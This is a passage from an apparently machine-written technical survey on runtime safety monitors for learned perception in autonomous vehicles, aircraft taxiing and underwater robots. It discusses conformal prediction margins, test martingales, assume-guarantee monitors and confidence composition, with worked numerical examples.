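Guerin and colleagues found a similar difference in the CARLA simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or a bounding box appeared suddenly. They scored this monitor on 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke, glare and noise. When they counted detection errors, the safety gain was 0.187, the remaining hazard 0.060 and the availability cost 0.065. When they counted accidents, the values were 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800, which means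 that the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and the car lost 80% of its driving time.

The penalty was so large because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If each image has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a car that processes ten images per second has a 60% chance of driving for one second without being stopped, and less than a 1% chance of driving for ten. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms before issuing a warning. That would reduce stops caused by isolated false alarms, but false alarms often come in groups because neighbouring images are similar. Waiting also leaves the vehicle less time to respond when an alarm is real.

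False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsafe landing areas for a drone in an emergency. If the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they scored the candidate areas separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone would land.

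These measures also help judge a monitor that learns readable rules about driving conditions. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur of images from BDD100K. Their software groups similar conditions around typical examples and learns a rule for each group that predicts whether the detector will miss something. The rules are fuzzy, so an image can partly belong to a group.

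The software learned ten groups from 6,127 images and marked two as unreliable: very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and certain images of city streets on overcast days. An engineer can read the rules for these groups and exclude the conditions from the ODD, which is hard to do with activations.

Salvi and colleagues then tested the rules as a monitor within the remaining ODD, which contained about 2,300 of the test images. They compared them with random alarms and three other learned classifiers. The table shows the scores when only dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead count:

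| Monitor | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

The paper's abstract reports a greater increase in safety than existing monitors achieve, but the fuzzy rules prevented none of the dangerous misses in this test. They reduced availability only slightly because they rarely raised an alarm. The neural network prevented most of the dangerous misses but also rejected about three quarters of the images.

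Even these differences are uncertain. The safety gain and the remaining hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images. The totals correspond to about 9 dangerous misses for the random alarms, 13 for the neural network and 11 for the fuzzy rules, so the researchers apparently did not test them all on the same images.

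## Margins estimated from data, and testing whether the data still apply

The lidar and camera proofs enlarge every box enough to cover the worst error that their premises allow, although most boxes need far less. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the enlargement from the errors a detector made on labelled data, and it does not require a maximum vehicle size. However, the enlarged boxes cover only a chosen share of objects, such as 95%, and only while the objects on the road resemble those in the data.

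### From ranked errors to an enlargement

Engineers first set aside a calibration set of n labelled objects that they did not use for training. For each object, a program calculates a score, which is the smallest distance that all four edges of the predicted box must move outwards for the box to cover the label. The score is negative if the box has room to spare on every side. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

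k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted share of failures and the brackets mean rounding up. On the road, the software enlarges every box by this score, and then

P(enlarged box covers the label) ≥ 1 − α

If the new object comes from the same source as the calibration objects, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This bound holds for any detector and any distribution of errors.

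Suppose the calibration set contains 19 vehicles with these scores in centimetres:

−12, −8, −5, −3, 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 16, 19, 23, 28, 34, 47, 310

The last score belongs to a 12-metre bus with a 5.8-metre box centred on it, so that 3.1 metres stick out at each end.

| Guaranteed coverage | Rank k | Enlargement on every side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 28 cm |
| 90% | 18 | 47 cm |
| 95% | 19 | 310 cm |
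| 99% | 20 | Unlimited |

For a 90% guarantee, the bus is one of the permitted failures and does not affect the enlargement. For 95%, it determines the enlargement for every vehicle. For 99%, the formula requires a 20th score, which does not exist, so no finite enlargement provides the guarantee. In general, engineers need at least 1/α − 1 calibration objects, where α is the permitted failure rate. That is 99 objects for a 99% guarantee and 999,999 for one failure in a million.

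The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 vehicles and a target of 90%, there is about an 8% chance that the enlargement covers fewer than 80% of new vehicles. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a four-legged robot and calibrated to a stricter target, so that their calibration set had a 99% chance of giving the coverage they wanted.

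### How large the boxes become

In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calibrated each edge of a camera detector's box separately, with a permitted failure rate of α per edge. A box fails if any of its four edges fails, so the guarantee for the whole box is 1 − 4α, which is only 60% at the α of 0.1 used in their main experiments. They compared a fixed enlargement in pixels with one scaled by the detector's uncertainty estimate for each edge.

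| Dataset | Boxes | Coverage, fixed / scaled | IoU with the label, fixed / scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% / 72% | 75% / 80% |
| BDD100K | 37,189 | 74% / 72% | 43% / 46% |
| CODA (unusual road scenes) | 4,931 | 72% / 70% | 45% / 51% |

If a box contains its label, an IoU of 43% means that the box has 2.3 times the label's area. The boxes on BDD100K were therefore already large at a coverage too low for any planner to rely on. The amount of calibration data also limits how strict a guarantee can be. With 80% of the KITTI boxes used for calibration, the strictest possible guarantee for a whole box is 99.7%, and each edge would then move by the largest error in the calibration set.

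Trucks may need a larger enlargement than cars, but an object's true class is unknown at run time. In the method of Ries and colleagues, the software compiles a set of plausible classes for each object and applies the largest enlargement for any class in the set. This protects a truck that the detector misclassifies as a car, as long as "truck" is in the set. On KITTI, the sets contained 1.8 classes on average, and the IoU with fixed enlargements fell from 75% to 68%.

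Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, limit an average loss per image instead of the chance of a failure per box. If λ is the enlargement and Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, between 0 and 1, the program chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the next image.

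The guarantee depends on the loss. One loss is the share of an image's objects that their boxes do not fully cover. Another is the uncovered share of each object's area, averaged over the image. Andéol and colleagues tested both on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With DETR and a limit of 5%, the best settings made boxes about 1.58 times as wide and tall for full coverage, but only 1.06 times for coverage by area. However, the area limit still allows every box to leave out 5% of its object, which could be 60 centimetres of the length of a 12-metre bus seen from the side.

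The enlargements for YOLOv8x were much larger, probably because of a software fault. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated one of the full-coverage tests with the official code and found boxes 2.6 times as wide and tall, compared with 6.1 in the original paper. They traced the difference to code that apparently misplaces the boxes when it processes several images of different sizes together. In their check, switching from single images to groups of eight cut the detector's average precision from 45% to 11%. The original results still met the 5% limit because conformal prediction can compensate for a badly broken detector by making the boxes very large, which is then the only sign of the fault.

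### Objects without a box

The guarantee of Ries and colleagues covers only the boxes that the detector outputs, so a vehicle with no box does not count as a failure. Andéol and colleagues account for missed objects in two steps. They first lower the confidence threshold until the detector keeps roughly as many boxes as there are objects, without checking where the boxes are. They then calibrate how much to enlarge the boxes by comparing each labelled object with the nearest box, even if that box belongs to something else. If the detector misses a bus beside a car, the bus counts as uncovered unless the car's enlarged box contains it. Missed objects therefore count toward the permitted loss or make every box larger.

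Nothing in this method limits false boxes. Taylor and colleagues counted them after calibrating the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x so that it missed at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. At night, the detector produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image on BDD100K, far too many for a planner. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001, so no threshold could have guaranteed a lower miss rate than that.

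### Exchangeability in place of a size limit

Conformal prediction replaces the size limit with the assumption that calibration and operating data are exchangeable, which means that every order of the combined data is equally likely. Someone given all the scores in a shuffled list could not tell which came from calibration and which from the road. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition.

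Changing light violates this assumption. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated the threshold on clear days and used it at night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects, above the permitted 20%. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but the software must then identify which condition applies, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

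A new city violates it too. A detector calibrated on the small cars of Karlsruhe would make larger errors among the longer cars of Phoenix, so its enlargement would be too small. Coverage on CODA still exceeded 60% for a detector trained only on BDD100K, but Ries and colleagues also took the calibration boxes from CODA. Their test therefore shows that calibration can make up for training on different data if someone labels data from the new place, but it doesn't show what happens without those labels.

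Successive video frames are not exchangeable because each one resembles the frame before it. If a detector underestimates a bus in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A calibration set of 10,000 frames from 50 encounters with vehicles therefore provides only about 50 independent pieces of evidence, enough for a guarantee of at most 98% per encounter.

Dixit and colleagues solved this for their robot by treating each room as a single calibration item. The score for a room is the enlargement that covers all its obstacles from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. This score still applies when a larger enlargement changes the robot's path and therefore what it sees, whereas errors recorded along the old path would not.

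A guarantee of 85% required enlarging the boxes by 73 centimetres on every side. Averaging over viewpoints instead reduced the enlargement to 2 centimetres. In a real room with 30 arrangements of chairs, the robot with the larger enlargement stayed safe in 90% of trials. With the smaller one, it mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and collided in half of them. The larger boxes did not block the robot, because its software kept only the space common to all its boxes so far. This method works for stationary chairs but not for moving traffic.

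Even when the data are exchangeable, average coverage can hide failures on rare vehicles. The earlier estimate for Los Angeles was that at least one vehicle in 40 is longer than 7 metres. A detector could cover none of these and still reach 95% overall if it covered 97.4% of the others. Engineers can calibrate long vehicles separately, but Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration objects per class. At that rate, engineers would have to label about 40,000 vehicles to find enough long ones.

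### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale checks exchangeability during operation by placing imaginary bets against it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends this procedure. For each new labelled object, the software calculates a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new object's score, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error has a p-value near 0. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy can make money on average.

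The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each object, the software multiplies the wealth by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The software raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c. For exchangeable data,

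P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

A threshold of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the vehicle drives. If every vehicle in a new city had a p-value of 0.1, the wealth would pass 100 after 14 vehicles.

A bettor who always bets on small p-values loses about 4.4% of the wealth per object while nothing is wrong. After 100 normal vehicles only about 1% is left, which delays a later alarm. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the wealth over the three bets and keep moving some of it between them. They also test a version that in effect starts a new bet at every object and adds up the winnings. This version no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but on average it runs for at least c objects before raising one. They set c to 20,000, which is 20 hours of driving for a car that meets 1,000 vehicles an hour.

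The test must use one score per vehicle, not one per frame. If a bus has a p-value of 0.05 in every frame, the wealth passes 100 after 13 frames, or 1.3 seconds at ten frames per second. The alarm would be correct, because video frames are not exchangeable, but it would not show whether the traffic had changed.

Prinster and colleagues measured the detection delay on tables of medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors after changing the relationship between inputs and labels. With the false-alarm limit at 1%, the martingales needed 115 to 192 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracks the error rate directly. At 1,000 observed vehicles an hour, the martingales' delay would be 7 to 12 minutes, even if every label arrived immediately. That is far too slow to protect the vehicle from the next bus it meets, though a badly calibrated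 detector could still be withdrawn on its first day in a new city.

An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. WATCH reweights the calibration data to match the new inputs and raises an alarm only if the errors still do not fit the reweighted data. On artificially brightened small photographs, it raised no alarm for mild changes that triggered the ordinary test, but did raise one at the strongest level. A later revision corrected a theorem behind the reweighting by adding a missing assumption, that new data may depend on which observations came before but not on their order. Video frames violate this assumption too, because each depends most on the latest one.

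### Testing without true labels

The main WATCH test needs the true label of each new object, which a vehicle seldom has. Annotators can label recordings that the vehicle uploads, but this takes days. The vehicle could get some labels sooner by itself. For example, a car overtaking a bus can measure the bus's full length, and its software could then score the box it predicted from behind. This would not provide scores for vehicles that the car does not pass.

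WATCH runs a secondary martingale on the inputs alone, which measures how far each new input is from its nearest neighbours in earlier data. It needs no labels and, unlike ordinary out-of-distribution scores, has a proven limit on its false-alarm rate. Like those scores, though, it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than incorrect bounding boxes. If only the main test raises an alarm, the inputs look normal but the detector's errors have changed, which a vehicle could not recognize without labels.

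*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for bad estimates. The method controlled false alarms on real datasets despite imperfect estimates. For a detector, the second model would have to flag a 5.8-metre box on a 12-metre bus as an error. If the model scores that box as normal, no calibrated threshold can help.

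Even with perfect labels, a martingale can miss a large change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of related numbers and moved their averages from (0, 0) to (20, 10), far enough that the old and new data did not overlap. The p-values stayed evenly spread and the wealth did not grow, because the relationship between the two numbers was unchanged. A smaller move, to (2, 2), changed that relationship and drove the wealth above 10²⁵⁵. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) states the general rule that no martingale can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its scores the same.

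Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the predictions remained valid after the undetected change, so missing such a change does not harm average coverage. But suppose the large errors in one city occur on parked cars and those in another city, equally frequent and equally large, occur on buses in the vehicle's path. The scores have the same distribution in both cities, so the martingale raises no alarm, although driving is more dangerous in the second. A separate martingale for long vehicles could detect the change, but it would need many labelled buses.

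### Statistical and worst-case margins compared

| | Worst-case enlargement | Conformal enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Covers every label if the errors are within tolerance | Covers a chosen share of labels on average |
| Main assumptions | Errors within tolerance; predicted size within the limit | Calibration and operating data are exchangeable |
| Check without labels | Exact for predicted size, none for the errors | Only whether the inputs have changed |
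| Evidence of a violation | A single box | A sequence of objects |

Conformal enlargements are usually smaller than those derived by proof. The camera proof requires tripling a box when the IoU may be as low as 0.5, while DETR's boxes grew by a factor of 1.58 in the COCO test. The two figures come from different detectors and data, and much of the difference arises because the conformal guarantee is weaker. A car that meets 1,000 vehicles an hour may leave 50 of them partly uncovered and still satisfy a 95% guarantee. Many of these boxes will be only centimetres too small, and engineers can choose to count a box as a failure only if the object also extends beyond the planner buffer. To guarantee at most one failure in a million, they would need a million labelled encounters, and the enlargement would then roughly equal the worst error among them.

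The worst-case proofs also rely on labelled data as evidence that the detector's errors stay within tolerance. Conformal prediction makes this dependence explicit and quantifies it.

Engineers could also combine the two methods by calculating the enlargement that Cheng's formulas require for each predicted size, then multiplying it by a factor determined from the calibration set. The guarantee would not need a maximum size, but a bus predicted as 5.8 metres long would still get the enlargement of a van.

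## Deriving and combining monitors for formally verified systems

Even if a detector's bounding box covers an object, the car may not stop in time. To prove that it will, engineers have to reason about the detector, the controller and the vehicle together, but a neural network is usually too large to include in such a proof. They can instead prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the network's outputs satisfy an assumption, and then monitor that assumption during operation.

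### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a system into components and proves a property of each one under assumptions about the others. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the statement that any system which contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. For two components that run together, the simplest rule is

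⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Suppose M₁ is a car with its braking controller, and M₂ is its camera with a learned detector. The car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Every tenth of a second the detector reports the distance, and the controller brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as a report is below 40 metres. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between reports. If the detector overestimates the distance by at most e metres, the car is at least 40 − e − 2 metres away when it starts to brake. It therefore stops in time if e is no more than about 4.6 metres, and this bound on the overestimate is the assumption A.

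This arithmetic proves the first premise. Proving the second would require showing that the detector's error stays below 4.6 metres for every image the camera could record, which nobody can do. A run-time monitor has to take the place of that proof, but it has no access to the true distance either.

### Monitors derived from a verified model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes an early method for deriving monitors from a verified model and explains it with a water tank. A controller sets the flow into or out of the tank, up to 1 litre per second either way, and runs again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres and its maximum is m, the controller may choose an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε. For example, if the tank holds 99 of its 100 litres and ε is 2, the inflow may be at most half a litre per second.

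The obvious monitor would check that the level stays below 100 litres, but it would raise an alarm only once the tank was overflowing. ModelPlex instead uses a theorem prover to turn the verified model into a condition on successive measurements. With x⁺ for the level after t seconds, its main parts are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f · t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

If the measurements satisfy the full condition, the safety proof covers the step that the system has just taken. Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors in this way:

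- The controller monitor checks a command before it takes effect. It would reject an inflow of 1 litre per second into the tank above and substitute a safe command.
- The model monitor compares the measured result with the predicted one. If half a litre per second raises the level from 99 to 99.8 litres in one second, a valve may be stuck.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the next step would remain safe even if the real system deviated from the model by a specified amount.

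The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation from the model only after it has happened. A later extension, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), proves that a fallback would keep the system safe if it took over where the deviation began. But the measurement that reveals the deviation comes later, so the system needs enough margin to stay safe until then.

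The extension also covers inaccurate sensors and quantities that no sensor measures. The monitor then has to rely on indirect evidence from how other quantities change over time, so it can miss a constant error. Suppose the detector in the braking example always overestimates the distance by 10 metres. The reported distance still falls by 2 metres every tenth of a second, as the model predicts for a car at 20 m/s. A monitor that checks only for consistency with the model raises no alarm, and the car hits the obstacle at 6 to 8 m/s.

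### Computing the assumption for a taxiing aircraft

In the braking example, the assumption follows from a line of arithmetic. For more complicated controllers, Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the assumption automatically. They studied an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

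In the coarsest version of the model, the position is left, centre or right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the line. The heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at just under 12 degrees. The network therefore has nine possible outputs, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right.

The researchers first checked that the system is safe if the network is always right. They then allowed the network to output anything at all and computed which sequences of outputs are harmless:

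1. Combine the model of controller and aircraft with an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far, and hide everything except the network's outputs.
2. Work backwards from the error state, and mark every state from which the aircraft can reach it before the network produces another output.
3. Merge states that a monitor cannot tell apart from the outputs alone. If one of the merged states is an error, treat them all as errors.
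4. Allow any sequence of outputs that cannot occur in the model, since it can do no harm there.
5. Delete the error state. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

The result is the weakest assumption, meaning it permits every sequence of outputs that guarantees safety in the model. The model of controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the assumption has seven. Computing it took less than a tenth of a second. With 101 position ranges instead of three, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

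The assumption works directly as a monitor. In the published code, its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach:

| Position and heading in the model | Commands that are safe next |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight or right |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight or left |
| Left, straight | Straight or right |
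| Left, pointing left | Right only |
| Right, straight | Straight or left |
| Right, pointing right | Left only |

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, which the monitor permits, and the model aircraft moves to the right of the taxiway, pointing right. From there, only a left turn is safe, so if the network repeats its mistake, the monitor flags a violation before the controller can act on it.

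The monitor infers the aircraft's position from the commands that the network's outputs have caused, without using any images. This works only if the aircraft starts on the centre line and responds to every command as the model predicts. A crosswind, for example, could push the aircraft away from the inferred position. Li and colleagues found that safety guarantees often depend on the starting conditions, as here, and they urge researchers to say so explicitly.

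A sequence of outputs can satisfy the assumption even if every output is wrong. If the network always reports that the aircraft is on the left and pointing right, the controller always goes straight. This is harmless in the model if the aircraft starts on the centre line, so the monitor never raises an alarm. If wind pushes the aircraft sideways, the same outputs let it drift off the taxiway, and the monitor still raises no alarm.

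Engineers can also use the tolerance for harmless errors when testing perception. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second assumption that includes the true position and heading, which are known for labelled images. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, for example, three of the nine outputs are acceptable, including "centre, pointing right". A test based on this assumption counts only potentially harmful errors.

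### How often the taxiing monitor would intervene

The researchers then added the monitor to a model of the whole system in PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such models. To represent the network, they ran it on 11,108 images and recorded how often it gave each output for each true position and heading. They used PRISM to confirm that, in the model, the aircraft with the monitor never violates either safety requirement. This shows that the monitor is correct for the model, but it is not evidence about a real aircraft, because a run in the model ends when the monitor intervenes, whereas a moving aircraft still has to stop.

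The probability of an intervention approaches 1 as the taxiing time increases, more slowly for a more accurate network. The paper shows this only as a trend, but its code lists the error rates of one version of the network in the coarsest model. With those rates, the monitor would abort a run after about 15 outputs on average. One reason is that this network classifies an aircraft pointing straight ahead as pointing left in 30% of cases. The calculation also treats successive errors as independent. On a real taxiway, glare can cause the same wrong output in image after image, which can lead to the repeated wrong turns that the monitor has to prevent.

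### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how far a network's output may differ from the truth without endangering the system. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs and must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the network's output lies in M(x) in every safe state and every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the controller keeps the system safe whichever output in M(x) it receives. These are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, with M as the assumption.

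Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends them to an aircraft that uses a camera to land and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The analysis also identifies conditions that could make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

A running system cannot check a contract directly because it does not know x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an output y, they consider all the true states that could have produced it:

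M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The software picks the most dangerous of these states and passes the corresponding values to the controller. Suppose tests show that the detector in the braking example can overestimate the distance by 8 metres, more than the proof allows. When the detector reports 46 metres, the true distance could be 38, so the software gives the controller 38 and the car brakes. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) takes a similar approach, assigning an error bound to each perceived value.

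Miao and colleagues learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, using a neural network that gives a range of answers instead of one. They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane, with three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe when the controllers received the true values, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the learned detectors. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

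In the 12 remaining cases, the true state was at some point outside the learned set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, a drive with 20 readings would include at least one 84% of the time, which means many misses must have been harmless. The controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same one, and another was safe in every case once its inputs were corrected.

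Like a length threshold, the method cannot distinguish a 5.8-metre van from a 12-metre bus predicted to be 5.8 metres long. The correction helps only if the training data include such a mistake, and the car then has to treat every 5.8-metre van as a possible bus.

Contracts and the taxiing monitor need outputs with a physical meaning, such as a distance or a heading. Some systems instead act on an embedding, a list of numbers from inside a network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a way to write monitoring rules for embeddings, but acknowledges that the distance between two embeddings may not match the distinction a rule has to make. For example, the embeddings of a van and a badly perceived bus could be close together.

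### Several assumptions in one formula

A proof about a whole vehicle usually rests on several assumptions, and a monitor can often give only a probability that each one holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose combining these probabilities into one estimate of whether the proof applies. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. One learned component finds obstacles with a forward sonar and reports the distance and size of the nearest one. Another estimates the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipeline. The verification relies on these assumptions, among others:

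- A1: The vehicle is in a state for which the verification succeeded. This restricts the true distance and size of any obstacle.
- A2: The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts.
- A3: The error in the obstacle's distance is within a bound.
- A4: The errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are within bounds.
- A5: The detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: The detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

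Not all of them matter at every moment. If the detector reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, A3 and A6 are. The proof therefore applies if

(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

A5 and A6 are swapped in the paper's printed formula, which contradicts the explanation beside it. A monitor built from that formula would ignore a missed obstacle whenever the detector reported no obstacle, which is when a miss is dangerous.

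The list also bounds the error in an obstacle's distance but not in its size. So if the detector perceives a wreck as half its real length, the wreck could violate A1 without any sign of this in the reported numbers, as the bus does on the road.

### Multiplying confidences

In a later study, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, compare several ways to combine the monitors. The simplest is to multiply their outputs M₁ to Mₙ:

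C = M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₙ

If one monitor gives 95% and another 90%, multiplying them gives a combined confidence of 85.5%. With five assumptions at 95% each, the combined confidence falls to 77%. If the assumptions are independent and each monitor is calibrated, this product is the probability that all the assumptions hold. A monitor is calibrated if its assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which it outputs 80%, and likewise for every other value.

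Dependence between assumptions can make the product too high or too low. The table shows the possibilities for two assumptions that each hold 90% of the time:

| How the assumptions fail | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81% | 99% |
| Always together | 90% | 90% |
| Never together | 80% | 100% |

When a safety argument needs all of its assumptions to hold, treating them as independent is conservative if they share a cause of violation. Ruchkin and colleagues write instead that it is conservative unless they share a cause. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities gives only 81%. A shared cause is dangerous when the argument needs only one of the assumptions to hold, as with redundant detectors, because both then fail 10% of the time rather than the 1% calculated by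 assuming independence.

A shared cause can also mislead the monitors. Murky water can make the sonar detector miss obstacles, report obstacles that aren't there and misjudge distances, all at once. If the monitors of the assumptions these errors violate rely on the same blurred image, they can all report high confidence when none is justified. The position paper therefore recommends a joint model for all the assumptions about one component.

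### The measured underwater case

The 2021 study tested the combination on a simpler version of the underwater vehicle task, with no obstacles. In a detailed simulator, the vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether its position and heading were in the verified region. The other checked whether the last four measurements fitted the verified model. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the runs, which limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

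The researchers adjusted each monitor on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The table shows how well the monitors' outputs predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe. The average error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeded that frequency in any of ten confidence ranges. A negative value means that the confidence was below the frequency in every range.

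| Monitor | AUROC | Average error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Fit with the model | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Square of the product | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The product predicted safety slightly better than the better monitor did and was less overconfident. Its overconfidence was still 0.18, so the vehicle could be safe in only about 72% of the cases where the product is 90%. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but doubled the average error, so the vehicle would often stop or call for help unnecessarily. Making the individual monitors more cautious had a similar effect.

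The study also proves an upper bound on the product's average error, which depends on the largest errors of the individual monitors. With the measured values of 0.41 and 0.32, the bound is at least 0.86. Since no error can exceed 1, this bound provides almost no assurance, although the measured error was far smaller. The data are also limited, since the 3,880 samples came from only 194 runs.

When the assumptions were violated, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases, so an alarm about them was a good warning of danger. How good a warning it is depends on how closely the assumptions match the system's real limits. For example, a bus slightly longer than Cheng's limit violates the assumption but is usually still inside its enlarged box.

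*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) avoids counting such harmless violations as danger. Before deployment, a model checker calculates the probability that the system stays safe for a set time from each possible state and command, and stores the results in a table. During operation, the software looks up the states the vehicle might be in and averages their values, weighted by how likely each state is. If the vehicle is 70% likely to be in a state with a 99% chance of staying safe, and 30% likely to be in one with a 60% chance, the estimate is about 87%.

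Cleaveland and colleagues proved that this estimate is never too optimistic on average if the model is conservative and the state probabilities are calibrated. They tested it on simulated water tanks. On a road, the state probabilities would have to come from the same kind of learned perception that produces the boxes. If the software assigns no probability to a 12-metre bus, it never looks up the table entry for one.

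## What the vehicle and the safety case do when an assumption fails

When a monitor reports that an assumption has failed, the vehicle has at most a few seconds to widen a margin, slow down, switch to a fallback or stop. The operator has days or weeks to decide whether the safety case still supports driving, and under what limits. The vehicle must respond to a single bus above the size limit, but one such bus gives the operator little information. If the fleet meets thousands of them in a month, the operator has to revise the argument, even if every vehicle handled them safely.

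### Responses on the road

The time available to respond depends on which manoeuvres the vehicle still has room for. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s when a monitor first detects an obstacle that the safety case does not cover, 50 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 metres, so the vehicle must start braking within (50 − 33.3)/20, or about 0.8 seconds. A monitor that waits for ten consistent frames at ten frames per second would take a full second and report too late. Gentler braking at 3 m/s² would take 66.7 metres, so it is already ruled out.

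*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends scaling the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the consequences. For the detector in the earlier examples, the responses could be:

| Report from the monitor | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Box of 12 by 2.55 m, above the limit of 6 by 2.5 m | Recompute the enlargement for this box |
| Box 40 m long | Re-examine the sensor data, treat the area as occupied and slow down |
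| Lidar points from an obstacle outside every box | Plan a path around them, or brake |
| Rain heavier than the limit | Slow down, then stop at a safe place if the rain continues |
| No data from the rain sensor | The same as for heavy rain |

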